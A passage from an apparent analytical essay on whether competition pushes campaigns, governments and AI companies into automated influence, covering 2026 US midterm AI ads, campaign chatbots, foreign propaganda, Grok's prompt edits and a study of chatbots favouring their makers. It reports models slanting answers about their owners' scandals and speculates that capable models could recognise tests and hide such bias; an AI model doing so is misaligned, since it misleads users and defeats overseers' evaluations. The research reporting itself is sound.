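AI companies' pledges also do little to restrain the shops that pay to use their models. Salvi and colleagues tested five models in the book experiment, including Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them when they were instructed to persuade. A model that mostly resists a sponsor's hint may still follow a shop's direct instructions. The mattress shop writes its own instructions and has few repeat customers to lose.

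## Are campaigns and governments being pushed into automated influence?

A political campaign has even less to fear from disappointing people than a mattress shop does. It needs each vote once, on a fixed date, and a voter who later feels misled can't take it back. A campaign also wants to beat a rival, and in the two-rival model that goal made even a small advantage worth having. So if competition pushes anyone into automated influence, it should push campaigns, and perhaps governments that treat each other as enemies.

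The US midterm elections of November 2026 are the best test so far of whether competition pushes campaigns into automated influence, because American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-generated advertising in 2024.

### Who bought the advertisements

The main record comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American election advertising. They looked for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, that journalists had reported as AI-made, or that contained recognisable AI images, and then added up what sponsors had paid to show them. Their first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), came to at least $19.7 million in late May. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gave the September figures, and EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported those for October.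 The most quoted total, at least $187 million, comes from a Wesleyan release of 29 October that Tadepalli (2026) cites in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

| Count up to | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | about $20 million | slightly below 83% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% |
| Mid-October | 220 | more than $137 million | 88% |
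| Late October | not given | at least $187 million | about 90% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which puts 2024 spending at about $62,000 or less. Deck also writes that Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads, whereas Tadepalli gives 90% as their share of the spending. Tadepalli's version fits the earlier counts better, because *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) reports that Republicans' share of the ads was 80% in September and still about 80% in mid-October, while their share of the money kept rising.

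The $187 million is the cost of showing the ads on television and online, and it includes the full cost of any ad with even one AI-generated scene. Campaigns probably paid far less for the AI itself. The total leaves out any AI ad that nobody recognised. The known AI ads were a small part of all campaign advertising. Going by the figures in Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), the total for AI ads grew by about $57 million between early September and mid-October, while advertisers spent roughly $950 million on Senate races alone. The newly counted AI ads, which covered other races too, came to about 6% of that Senate spending.

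Some of the ads were jokes that could hardly deceive anyone, such as one showing a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles dressed as Batman. Others made opponents appear to say things they hadn't said. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes a Republican ad in which a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out his real old posts and added comments he had never made. That ad had a faint "AI generated" label in a corner, but in Wesleyan's September count, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, didn't disclose the use of AI.

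### Why the other party didn't follow

From early September to late October, Republican spending on known AI ads rose from about $66 million to about $168 million, while spending by everyone else, including Democrats, rose only from about $14 million to about $19 million. This suggests that competitive pressure was not strong, since strong pressure should have made Democrats hurry to catch up.

Shuham's explanation is that many Americans were angry about AI and the data centres that run it, and Democrats were campaigning on that anger. A Democrat who attacked data centres in a speech and used AI in an ad would have looked foolish. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) likewise reports that Democrats were betting that voters' concern would make the technology a liability. In the model's terms, the two parties had different values of *c*, the cost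 to whoever uses the influence. Even if both parties wanted to win equally badly, one could find the ads worth buying while the other did not.

Republicans seem to have been copying their own side more than their opponents. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) and a Reuters review cited by The Express Tribune (2026) both say that Republicans followed the White House, which had been posting AI-generated videos praising President Trump and mocking his critics. Their voters were also slightly less sceptical of AI than Americans in general. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% mostly bad.

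Republican campaigns also used AI where voters couldn't see it. Axios describes one platform that forecasts public opinion with simulated people and another that scans millions of social media sites a day for shifts in mood. Campaigns can also use AI to predict how voters will respond to an ad before showing it. El and Zou did something similar in their experiment, where training on a simulated audience's choices often made messages less honest. A campaign that picks its ads this way could also become less honest. Because the public never sees the tool, the backlash that deterred Democrats from AI videos would do little to stop them from using it.

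Campaigns widely held back from using AI in 2024, but restraint in one election doesn't guarantee it in the next. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and found that only a handful of candidates were using AI. Internal polls had told campaigns that voters were nervous about it, and three of the companies said campaigns would buy only if the public never found out. Two years later, with better and cheaper video, Republicans had largely dropped their caution. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, expects that Democrats may also come to see AI ads as too compelling to ignore. He was impressed by a Republican ad that showed the Democrat Sherrod Brown as a party guest who pockets a noisemaker and refuses to leave.

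### Did the ads win votes?

Before the election, strategists thought AI-generated political ads worked. The Express Tribune reported that the ads appeared to be effective, citing a study in which people struggled to identify deepfakes, fake videos of real people saying or doing things they never said or did. After the election, Javaid (2026) reported the opposite in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans had lost up and down the ballot, and Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes had targeted most, had won.

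Tadepalli, who writes about AI on the blog Beyond Imitation, goes further and treats the election as evidence that AI persuasion fails outside experiments. Tadepalli cites Poynter, an American journalism institute, for the campaigns' admission that the ads hadn't been very effective. The main argument is that if AI messages changed minds, Republicans, who used them most, should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed, and so done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

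But nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the AI ads. Suppose the ads gained them half a point, while polling errors and other events after the last polls favoured Democrats by four and a half. That would produce the published four-point result. So would ads that cost Republicans half a point, if the other factors favoured Democrats by three and a half.

Timing is a problem too, because the ad about Brown appeared in April. If it changed any voters' minds that spring, the summer polls already reflected the change, so it can't explain a gap between the last poll and the result. Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as reaching too few of one party's supporters.

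From 28 September to 11 October, $267 million of Senate advertising supported Republicans and $196 million supported Democrats, and the gap had been wider in the previous two weeks. It would be too strong to conclude, by Tadepalli's reasoning, that the Republican losses count against ordinary advertising as well. Parties often spend most where they fear losing, so heavy spending and bad results can go together even when each ad helps a little.

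The result does count against very large effects. Chatbots moved voters by around ten points in the Canadian and Polish experiments, and if AI ads had moved the whole electorate that much, Republicans would probably have noticed. But few people expected effects that large. Ordinary political advertising usually moves the vote by less than one point, and AI video is mostly a cheaper way to make an ordinary ad. To learn whether AI ads also work better, a campaign would need a field experiment, which is a randomised experiment in people's ordinary lives. The campaign could show an AI-made ad in some randomly chosen districts, a conventional ad with the same message in others and no ad in the rest, and then compare the votes. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers in one study were more likely to prefer ads made by people, but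 consumers' preferences are only weak evidence of how ads affect votes.

The election is a better test of a different premise, that rivals who refuse to use AI's influence lose ground to those who use it. Democrats mostly refused the ads and won, even though an opponent spent about nine times as much on them as everyone else combined. Refusing may have lost them a few votes, but clearly not enough to change the result.

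### Chatbots that text voters

Text-message conversations used to need a volunteer at the other end, and a chatbot replaces that volunteer. This is a much purer case of automated influence than using AI to make a television ad. Television ads have always reached millions of people without anyone having to speak to them, so AI saves little labour there beyond the filming.

Several campaigns tried AI chatbots in 2026. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that developers had taught to sound like the candidate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. Parsi used the chatbots anyway because, he said, people should feel that someone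 was listening to them. He called it probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He didn't mention an opponent's bots, but the argument for capture roughly predicts that an underdog with little money, like Parsi, would overcome his own objections to the tool.

Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

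Tadepalli counts this as a failure. The audience is tiny, but an hour is more than four times as long as the conversations in which AI beat elite debaters. If 340 of every 100,000 voters it texted had the kind of open conversation that raised support for a basic income by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 71 supporters, or 0.07 points, and most of that gain would fade within a month. This would matter only in an extremely close race, though it may still be a bargain if the texts cost almost nothing.

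Even 71 may be too many. People who spend an hour texting a candidate's bot may already be supporters, or bored, or trying to make it say something silly. The reply rate measures attention, not how persuasive the bot was once people replied. It also needs to be compared with the reply rate for human volunteers, whose texts people ignore too. The figure does support the explanation Simon and Tadepalli share, that AI is persuasive when people listen but most of the time they don't. Velez and colleagues' covert experiment also supports this explanation.

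### Foreign influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer reasons to hold back. Their operators use false names, so being exposed does them little harm, and they don't answer to the voters they mislead.

AI companies can see some of this work because propagandists use their products. OpenAI began publishing reports on it in May 2024. The first covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, devised in 2020 to compare how far such operations spread:

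1. The posts stay in one community on one platform.
2. They reach several communities on one platform, or appear on several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each.
3. They spread through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside the platforms repeat them.
5. Celebrities or politicians amplify them.
6. They bring about a change in policy or a call for violence.

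None of the five rated higher than 2. As Tadepalli notes, many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These ratings are from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones, and it has some interest in showing that misuse of its products achieves little. Most importantly, the scale measures reach rather than persuasion. A post could rate 2 and convert everyone who saw it, or rate 5 because a celebrity shared it to mock it.

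By the autumn of 2026, governments had found more routine uses for AI. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes two cases from Anthropic's threat report of that September. Propagandists working for the Iranian state had planned the Supreme Leader's funeral with help from Claude, and had also used it to write the doctrine behind their influence operations. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state media outlet, had used it to produce articles.

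The three nouns in DiResta's title refer to different things. AI helps with production, and DiResta accepts that it can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda. It is still unclear whether the propaganda persuades anyone. Persuasion also doesn't guarantee power, since a government gains nothing from a changed opinion until it affects a vote, a law or a war. A government may also gain power without persuading people, for instance if officials in the target country worry so much about an operation that they stop trusting their own elections.

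AI can spread through propaganda offices while its effects remain hard to find, because it saves time. An official who uses Claude to write in an hour what used to take a day has a reason to keep using it, whether or not anyone believes the result. Most offices adopt AI for the same reason. So a report that Iran or Russia uses AI for propaganda is good evidence that AI makes propaganda faster to produce, but weak evidence that rivals are forcing each other to use it.

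### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for videos of fake whistleblowers.

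The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. So did the AI summary at the top of Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention it. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's centre on foreign malign influence, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She explains that by presenting the claim as an answer, the chatbots gave it an authority that a post from an unknown account lacks.

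Brandt traces the failure to a "data void", a subject on which reliable information doesn't exist yet. Journalists need time to check an accusation. Until they publish, a search may find only the false posts, and a model that summarises search results will summarise those. Search engines had the same problem with Russian propaganda in the previous decade.

Russia has long used other people's credibility to spread its messages. It placed articles in independent American outlets under a false name in 2016, recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020, and secretly paid popular right-wing commentators in 2024. Each scheme took months of work with real people. The chatbots repeated the video's claim within a day, for free, and Brandt says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was even targeting them.

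Neither Google nor Microsoft wanted this result, and in September both had announced safeguards for the midterms. The result is an example of the by-product route to capture. Competition may have played a part, since an assistant that declines to discuss the morning's news looks worse than one that answers. But Brandt's proposed remedy is modest. Chatbots could warn users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines already do, and a company seems unlikely to lose many customers by doing so.

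The effect on voters is unknown. Many of the 850,000 viewers may not have lived in Texas, and nobody has published a count of how many people asked a chatbot about the accusation in those hours. Talarico's victory doesn't show what the effect was, for the same reason that the Republican losses don't show whether AI ads work. Nimmo devised his scale before chatbots answered questions about the news, so it has no step for spread through their answers.

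### What armed forces ask for

Armed forces have long used leaflets, radio and rumours against their enemies, and some now say they want AI for the same work. In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a document in which US Special Operations Command listed technology it hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. The list included groups of language models that would work together to increase the scale of influence operations, both to "influence foreign target audiences" and to "suppress dissenting arguments". The command said it wanted them because online debate moves too fast for its personnel to keep up. Speed was also AI's main advantage over the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

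China's armed forces publish less about what they buy, so outsiders depend on articles by military researchers and on foreign assessments. In 2019 Li Bicheng, a researcher with a long career in Chinese military institutions, and two colleagues proposed that AI agents could steer opinion online. In its 2023 report on Chinese military power, the US Defense Department describes "cognitive domain operations", which combine psychological warfare with cyber operations. The department judges that China would probably use them to discourage the United States from joining a future conflict, or to divide a society.

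These documents record wishes and plans, and none of them measures whether AI has changed the behaviour of an enemy soldier or a foreign public. They can still drive adoption because each side's planners read about the other's ambitions long before either has results. This is Dafoe's vicarious selection, and how well it works depends on how accurately planners predict what will succeed. An American officer who reads about China's plans learns what Chinese officers hope to do, but may have to guess whether it would work.

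An earlier American operation shows how one side's propaganda can prompt the other's. Reuters reported in 2024 that during the Covid-19 pandemic the US military had used hundreds of fake accounts to turn people in the Philippines against China's vaccine. The operation was partly retaliation for Chinese officials blaming the United States for the pandemic. It didn't need generative AI. Much of the potential harm was to Filipinos, who belonged to neither side and needed vaccines.

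### Buying out of fear

In the model of two rivals, both sides buy systems that work, and their gains cancel out. Fear can start a similar race even when the systems don't work.

Suppose a company offers a campaign a persuasion tool that it says will improve the candidate's margin by one point. Spending the same money on ordinary advertising would improve the margin by 0.05 points. The campaign manager gives the company's claim a 10% chance of being true, so the tool's expected gain is 0.1 points, twice the gain from advertising, and the manager buys it. The calculation is the same if the other side already has the tool, because buying it would then cancel a possible one-point disadvantage. Both managers therefore buy the tool, even though each thinks it is 90% likely to be useless.

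Campaign managers also have a personal reason to buy these tools. Wasting a little of the donors' money on a useless one is easier to defend than refusing one and then losing by half a point.

One objection is that disappointed buyers stop buying. In this example, the tool is worth its price only if the chance that it works is above 5%. A manager who lowers the estimate from 10% to 3% after a season of poor results will spend the money on something else, and the race ends when the rival's manager does the same. The campaigns that held back in 2024 did so partly because of evidence from their own polls, and campaigns that did use the tools had poor results.

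The reply depends on buyers being able to tell that the results are poor, which is hard in elections. Suppose races typically finish about four points away from the final polls, for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if someone randomly assigned a tool to half of all races, it would take about 1,000 races to distinguish a half-point effect from chance, and there were only 35 Senate races in 2026. A field experiment on individual voters is far more efficient and could detect a two-point shift with about 10,000 survey answers. But detecting a half-point shift would take about 160,000, which few campaigns can collect. Buyers are therefore least able to measure the small effects that decide very close races, so sellers can keep promising them.

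Strategists have already found reasons to continue after 2026. Republicans told Javaid (2026) that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid adds that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Such targeting may help less than they hope, since personal information added less than half a point on average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The strategists could be right that better ads will work better, but they could have said the same after any result.

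Price matters as much as evidence. If the tool in the example became ten times cheaper, it would be worth buying at anything above a 0.5% chance of working, and hardly any run of bad results would push a manager's estimate that low. Generative AI has cut the cost of making a fake video or holding a text conversation, so poor results discourage people less than they used to. They should still discourage a campaign whose voters dislike AI, because using it also hurts the campaign's reputation. They do much less to deter an anonymous group abroad. Storm-1516 made a very similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024. Walz lost and Talarico won, but the group can't tell from either result whether its video changed any votes.

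## Could AI influence weaken the institutions that restrain competition?

The campaigns and governments described so far used AI to gain votes or to hurt an enemy. AI companies also have an interest in what voters and officials decide about AI itself. Makers of other dangerous products have fought regulation too, but AI companies have a product that can discuss its own regulation with anyone who asks, including the official drafting it.

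This makes the argument for capture harder to answer. Its fourth premise, that no one can enforce a general refusal, looks doubtful in a country with working courts and regulators. But if AI's influence weakens those institutions, a premise that is false today could be true in ten years. Competitors would then be freer to use AI's influence, which could weaken the institutions further.

1. Companies compete to build AI that people like, trust and use, and so end up with AI that has a lot of influence.
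2. The owners use that influence on public opinion and policy, or their AI favours them without instructions to do so.
3. Governments weaken the rules that limited what the companies could do.
4. With fewer limits, the companies compete harder and build more influential AI, which starts the loop again.

A loop like this can level off. Suppose AI companies get a government to drop ten rules, and the extra freedom gives them enough extra influence to remove half as many in the next round. The government drops 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, and the total levels off at 20, twice the original loss. If each round instead removes 10% more rules than the one before, the losses run 10, 11, 12.1 and continue until no rules are left. And if voters resent the influence, a round may restore rules. So the argument holds only if each round is at least as strong as the last, and showing that a loop exists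 doesn't establish that.

Railway, oil and tobacco companies turned profits into political influence and used it to fight regulation, but governments regulated all three anyway. If AI companies use only lobbyists and donations, as those companies did, we have no special reason to think they'll escape regulation. AI would be different if the AI itself changed people's minds about the rules.

### Why institutions respond to people

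*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system follows its instructions. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, boycotting and going on strike, but the paper suggests that they may have more influence because institutions need them to function.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies try to please people because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even beliefs depend on people to spread them, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with those communities.

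If AI does the work, these ties weaken. Dockworkers who oppose a government can close its ports by striking. Once machines run the ports, the dockworkers can still vote, but their strikes no longer have any effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens.

The pressure then spreads to politics, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on politicians and advertising to win policies that bring in more. Remedies can also make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but citizens now depend on the government for money, and it no longer depends on them for taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI also has power over what they read.

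In this account, persuasion is only one thing that weakens restraint. Citizens could understand exactly what was happening and still lack the leverage to stop it.

### Would people really lose their leverage?

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that the economy, culture and the state keep each other in check. They answer that the same connections can do harm, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both policy and culture. But tobacco is an awkward example for them, because governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising and smoking in public while the companies were still rich. The industry delayed restraint for decades but didn't prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that the voters and officials who beat the tobacco companies still had the leverage that AI might take away.

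In an August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, Rob Wiblin suggested that if people own all the AI systems, they will receive the profits and be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep some small share forever.

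Wiblin's other objection was that people without jobs should become more powerful, because they would have more time for politics and AI to help them with it. Duvenaud thinks this is why governments would crack down. He said a state can tolerate road blockades while most people have to be at work, but not when 30% or 40% of the population has nothing else to do. It would also have less reason to let people move freely, since it would no longer need them to get to their jobs.

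That answer depends heavily on the order of events. If AI replaces office workers before it replaces the police, a government would face millions of angry citizens while it still relied on human officers to control them, and some of those officers would have relatives in the crowd. People might win lasting protections in those years. Duvenaud himself expects a long comfortable period first, in which goods and services get much cheaper and nobody has much reason to take more away from people. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so large that people must compete with it for land or power. The earlier comfort could make people less inclined to demand protections while they still can.

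Employers, tax offices and armies still depend on people, so people's loss of economic leverage explains little about AI policy in 2026. But persuasion could already be having an effect, and there is some evidence about that.

### Chatbots that take their owner's side

In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed a change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each question. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes the company's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI later published the prompts.

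PolitiFact reports that users had already discovered in February that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk, xAI's founder. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that time too, according to The Decoder (2025).

Both episodes are direct examples of AI influence. A single edit to a prompt put a political message about South Africa into conversations across a large platform, without lobbyists or advertisements. But the message had nothing to do with AI policy, there is no sign that a rival pushed xAI into it, and users noticed it immediately. The February change is closer to what the loop requires, because it protected the owner's reputation and was much harder to spot in a single conversation.

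In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for this subtler kind of favouritism. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and the link-sharing site Hacker News, and had 21 models discuss them, three from each company. The 25 question templates included some on whether the story was accurate and one on whether it was a reason to regulate the company more. Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company, without being told which model had written it.

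Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourably models treated their own maker, after adjusting for differences between the stories, models, questions and judges. Comparing average scores would be misleading because some companies have worse scandals and some models are harsher about everyone. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means a model's answers are entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies. The table's last column converts their estimates into points on the judges' scale.

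| Company | Favouritism towards itself (95% confidence interval) | In points on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | −0.04 |

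The results for the top four companies are very unlikely to be chance. In one answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a rival's allegation of improper data harvesting was not a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and that regulation should follow evidence, "not competitive panic". Finke and Casper picked that example because it was unusually favourable. A reader of an ordinary answer would probably not notice a difference of 0.14 points, or even 0.59.

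The study doesn't show what caused the favouritism. A company may have trained its models to protect the company. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic's published guidelines tell Claude to be even-handed, but also to be quite cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation. A company could also have caused the favouritism by accident, perhaps by training a model on its employees' writing. Or a model may have developed the habit itself, because protecting its maker helps to preserve the model.

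All seven companies would benefit from flattering coverage, but three have models with no measurable favouritism, so competition evidently leaves companies some choice. At the other four, where favouritism was clear, the newest and most capable models showed the least. That could be progress or coincidence, or the newer models may have behaved better because they detected a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models expressed such suspicions, for example that the user was testing them with invented documents. But this probably made those models more dismissive of bad news about Anthropic, so it may have raised their estimated favouritism.

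The loop also needs AI to protect the industry as a whole, but Finke and Casper found that models protect individual companies. Someone who suspects Grok of going easy on xAI can ask Gemini. A bias shared by all the models would be the worrying one for a rule that would bind every AI company, and Finke and Casper couldn't have detected it because they compared the models with one another. They also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

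### Fake accounts, influencers and election money

As far as anyone can tell, attempts to change AI policy itself have used more traditional methods. In November 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project reported finding more than 400 apparently fake accounts that sided with the AI chipmaker Nvidia in the dispute over selling advanced chips to China. The accounts had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit over the previous year, according to Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, which presents the group's findings. They posed as ordinary people, mostly Americans, including a nurse's aide and a data scientist. Their posts attacked export controls, defended Nvidia's chief executive, and dismissed calls to slow AI down.

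The Midas Project traces the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. It is unclear who paid for the campaign. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to identify the source.

It's also unclear whether AI wrote the posts. Tadepalli uses the accounts as an example of AI persuasion that doesn't work, but attributes them to AI based on an impression of their style, which Tadepalli parodies as "Claudish". Six accounts defended Huang in nearly identical words, which a language model could easily have varied. If people wrote them, the posts aren't evidence about AI persuasion, whether or not they worked.

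Tadepalli doubts that a random anonymous account ever changed anyone's mind about chip exports. That seems right, but the accounts may have been meant to apply pressure rather than to persuade. They replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for export controls, and they insulted members of Congress who criticised the chip sales. A politician who gets many hostile replies may conclude that voters care about chip exports far more than they do. AI could produce this sort of pressure for very little money, even if it never persuaded any voters.

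Other campaigns on the same issue used people. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* that more than 80 influencers, with a combined 14 million followers, took money to praise the exports. In January, Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* had raised suspicions of a similar campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to review exports of advanced chips much as the United States reviews arms sales. This is ordinary lobbying with hidden payments and an audience that had chosen to listen.

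The industry's election spending is also ordinary political money. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. People can use AI wealth to fund political campaigns, as they can with oil wealth, but this spending isn't evidence that AI systems win political arguments for their owners.

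AI companies also back opposing sides. Microsoft endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act that the pundits attacked, and Anthropic funded a group opposing Leading the Future. In the loop, the owners of AI all want weak rules, but a company may want a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. Export controls on chips fit the loop especially poorly. They limit what Nvidia can sell, but the United States also uses them to stay ahead of China, so they are as much a way for states to compete as a restraint on their competition.

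### Public opinion

Americans are wary of AI, which suggests that its owners are not successfully using it to win people over. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. The following month, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

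Companies whose models out-argue elite debaters are losing the public argument about their own product, even though one of them has a billion weekly users. This is strong evidence that the loop has not taken hold of American opinion so far.

It's weaker evidence about what the companies could do if they tried. Opinion might have been even worse without chatbots. Judging AI ads from the election results has the same problem. And most AI companies may never have seriously tried. OpenAI's published rules, for example, forbid its models from steering users towards an agenda of their own.

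Fake accounts can also work against the AI industry. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reports that X warned of suspected Chinese accounts spreading posts against data centres and said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. X has a stake in this because Musk runs both X and an AI business. In July 2026, Representative Gooden's office (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American AI policy. Such accusations may be true, but they also help the industry by making it easier to dismiss people who just don't want a data centre next door.

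Hostile public opinion restrains companies only if governments act on it. Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human oversight and failing to deliver it, because competition will constrain them. He says nobody got a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. If he's right, restraint could fail without AI persuading anyone. But this is the usual argument that competition between states undermines restraint, and it again depends on how much a country loses by holding back.

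An owner could also focus on a few hundred legislators and their staff instead of the public. Duvenaud thinks politicians will gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He doesn't think this is bad in the short run, since good advice may help them represent voters better. But an aide might ask a chatbot whether a scandal at the company that made it calls for new rules. Unlike most users of Velez and colleagues' covert assistant, the aide has raised the subject and wants an answer. Even slight favouritism toward the company could then matter, especially if the aide copies the answer into a briefing.

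### What concentration or more capable AI would change

Suppose four companies each have a quarter of the users, and each company's chatbot plays down its maker's scandals. When one company has a scandal, a quarter of the people who ask about it get the softened version. If one company instead has 80% of the users, 80% of the people who ask about its scandals get the softened version, and far fewer hear a different answer from a friend. Finke and Casper add that people's biases differ, while hundreds of millions of copies of a model share the same bias.

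AI influence may matter even more if one owner controls both a chatbot and the feed that determines what people see. The owner of a social network already has the attention that persuasive chatbots have mostly failed to get. Musk said in October 2025 that Grok reads every post on X to recommend content. Tadepalli, who is otherwise sceptical about AI persuasion, sets this kind of influence aside and grants that an AI in charge of a platform could manipulate its recommendations. An owner could show posts supporting a new AI law to fewer people without presenting any argument they could object to.

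More capable AI could hide its favouritism better. Finke and Casper needed thousands of scored answers to detect favouritism in 2026 models, and a model that reliably recognised tests could avoid showing it during them. But regulators would also have more capable AI. They could use models from several companies to check a lobbyist's claims, which would help most while those companies still compete with one another.

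The larger change would come if AI took over most paid work, because people would then have less leverage whatever they believed. Duvenaud therefore wants governments to get much better at forecasting and coordination before it is obvious that they no longer need people's work. He fears that after that, people will no longer have the power to insist on these improvements.

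## When have people turned down technologies that promised an advantage?

Voters, scientists and officials have stopped technologies, including some that promised billions of dollars a year. If competition always decided the outcome, these refusals would not have lasted, or would have ruined the people who made them. Two collections of cases help test that.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveyed dozens of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. He defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology, though his survey also covers long delays. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. States also abandoned most of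 the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then study the promising ones. They have finished three studies, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates they haven't investigated, including airships and fracking.

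Both collections were compiled by looking for refusals, so they can disprove the claim that nobody ever refuses, but they can't show how often people do. Maas thinks such lists are probably too short, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace. But they can also include cases that don't belong, as his does with the Tokugawa ban on firearms, which is mostly a myth.

### Three expensive refusals

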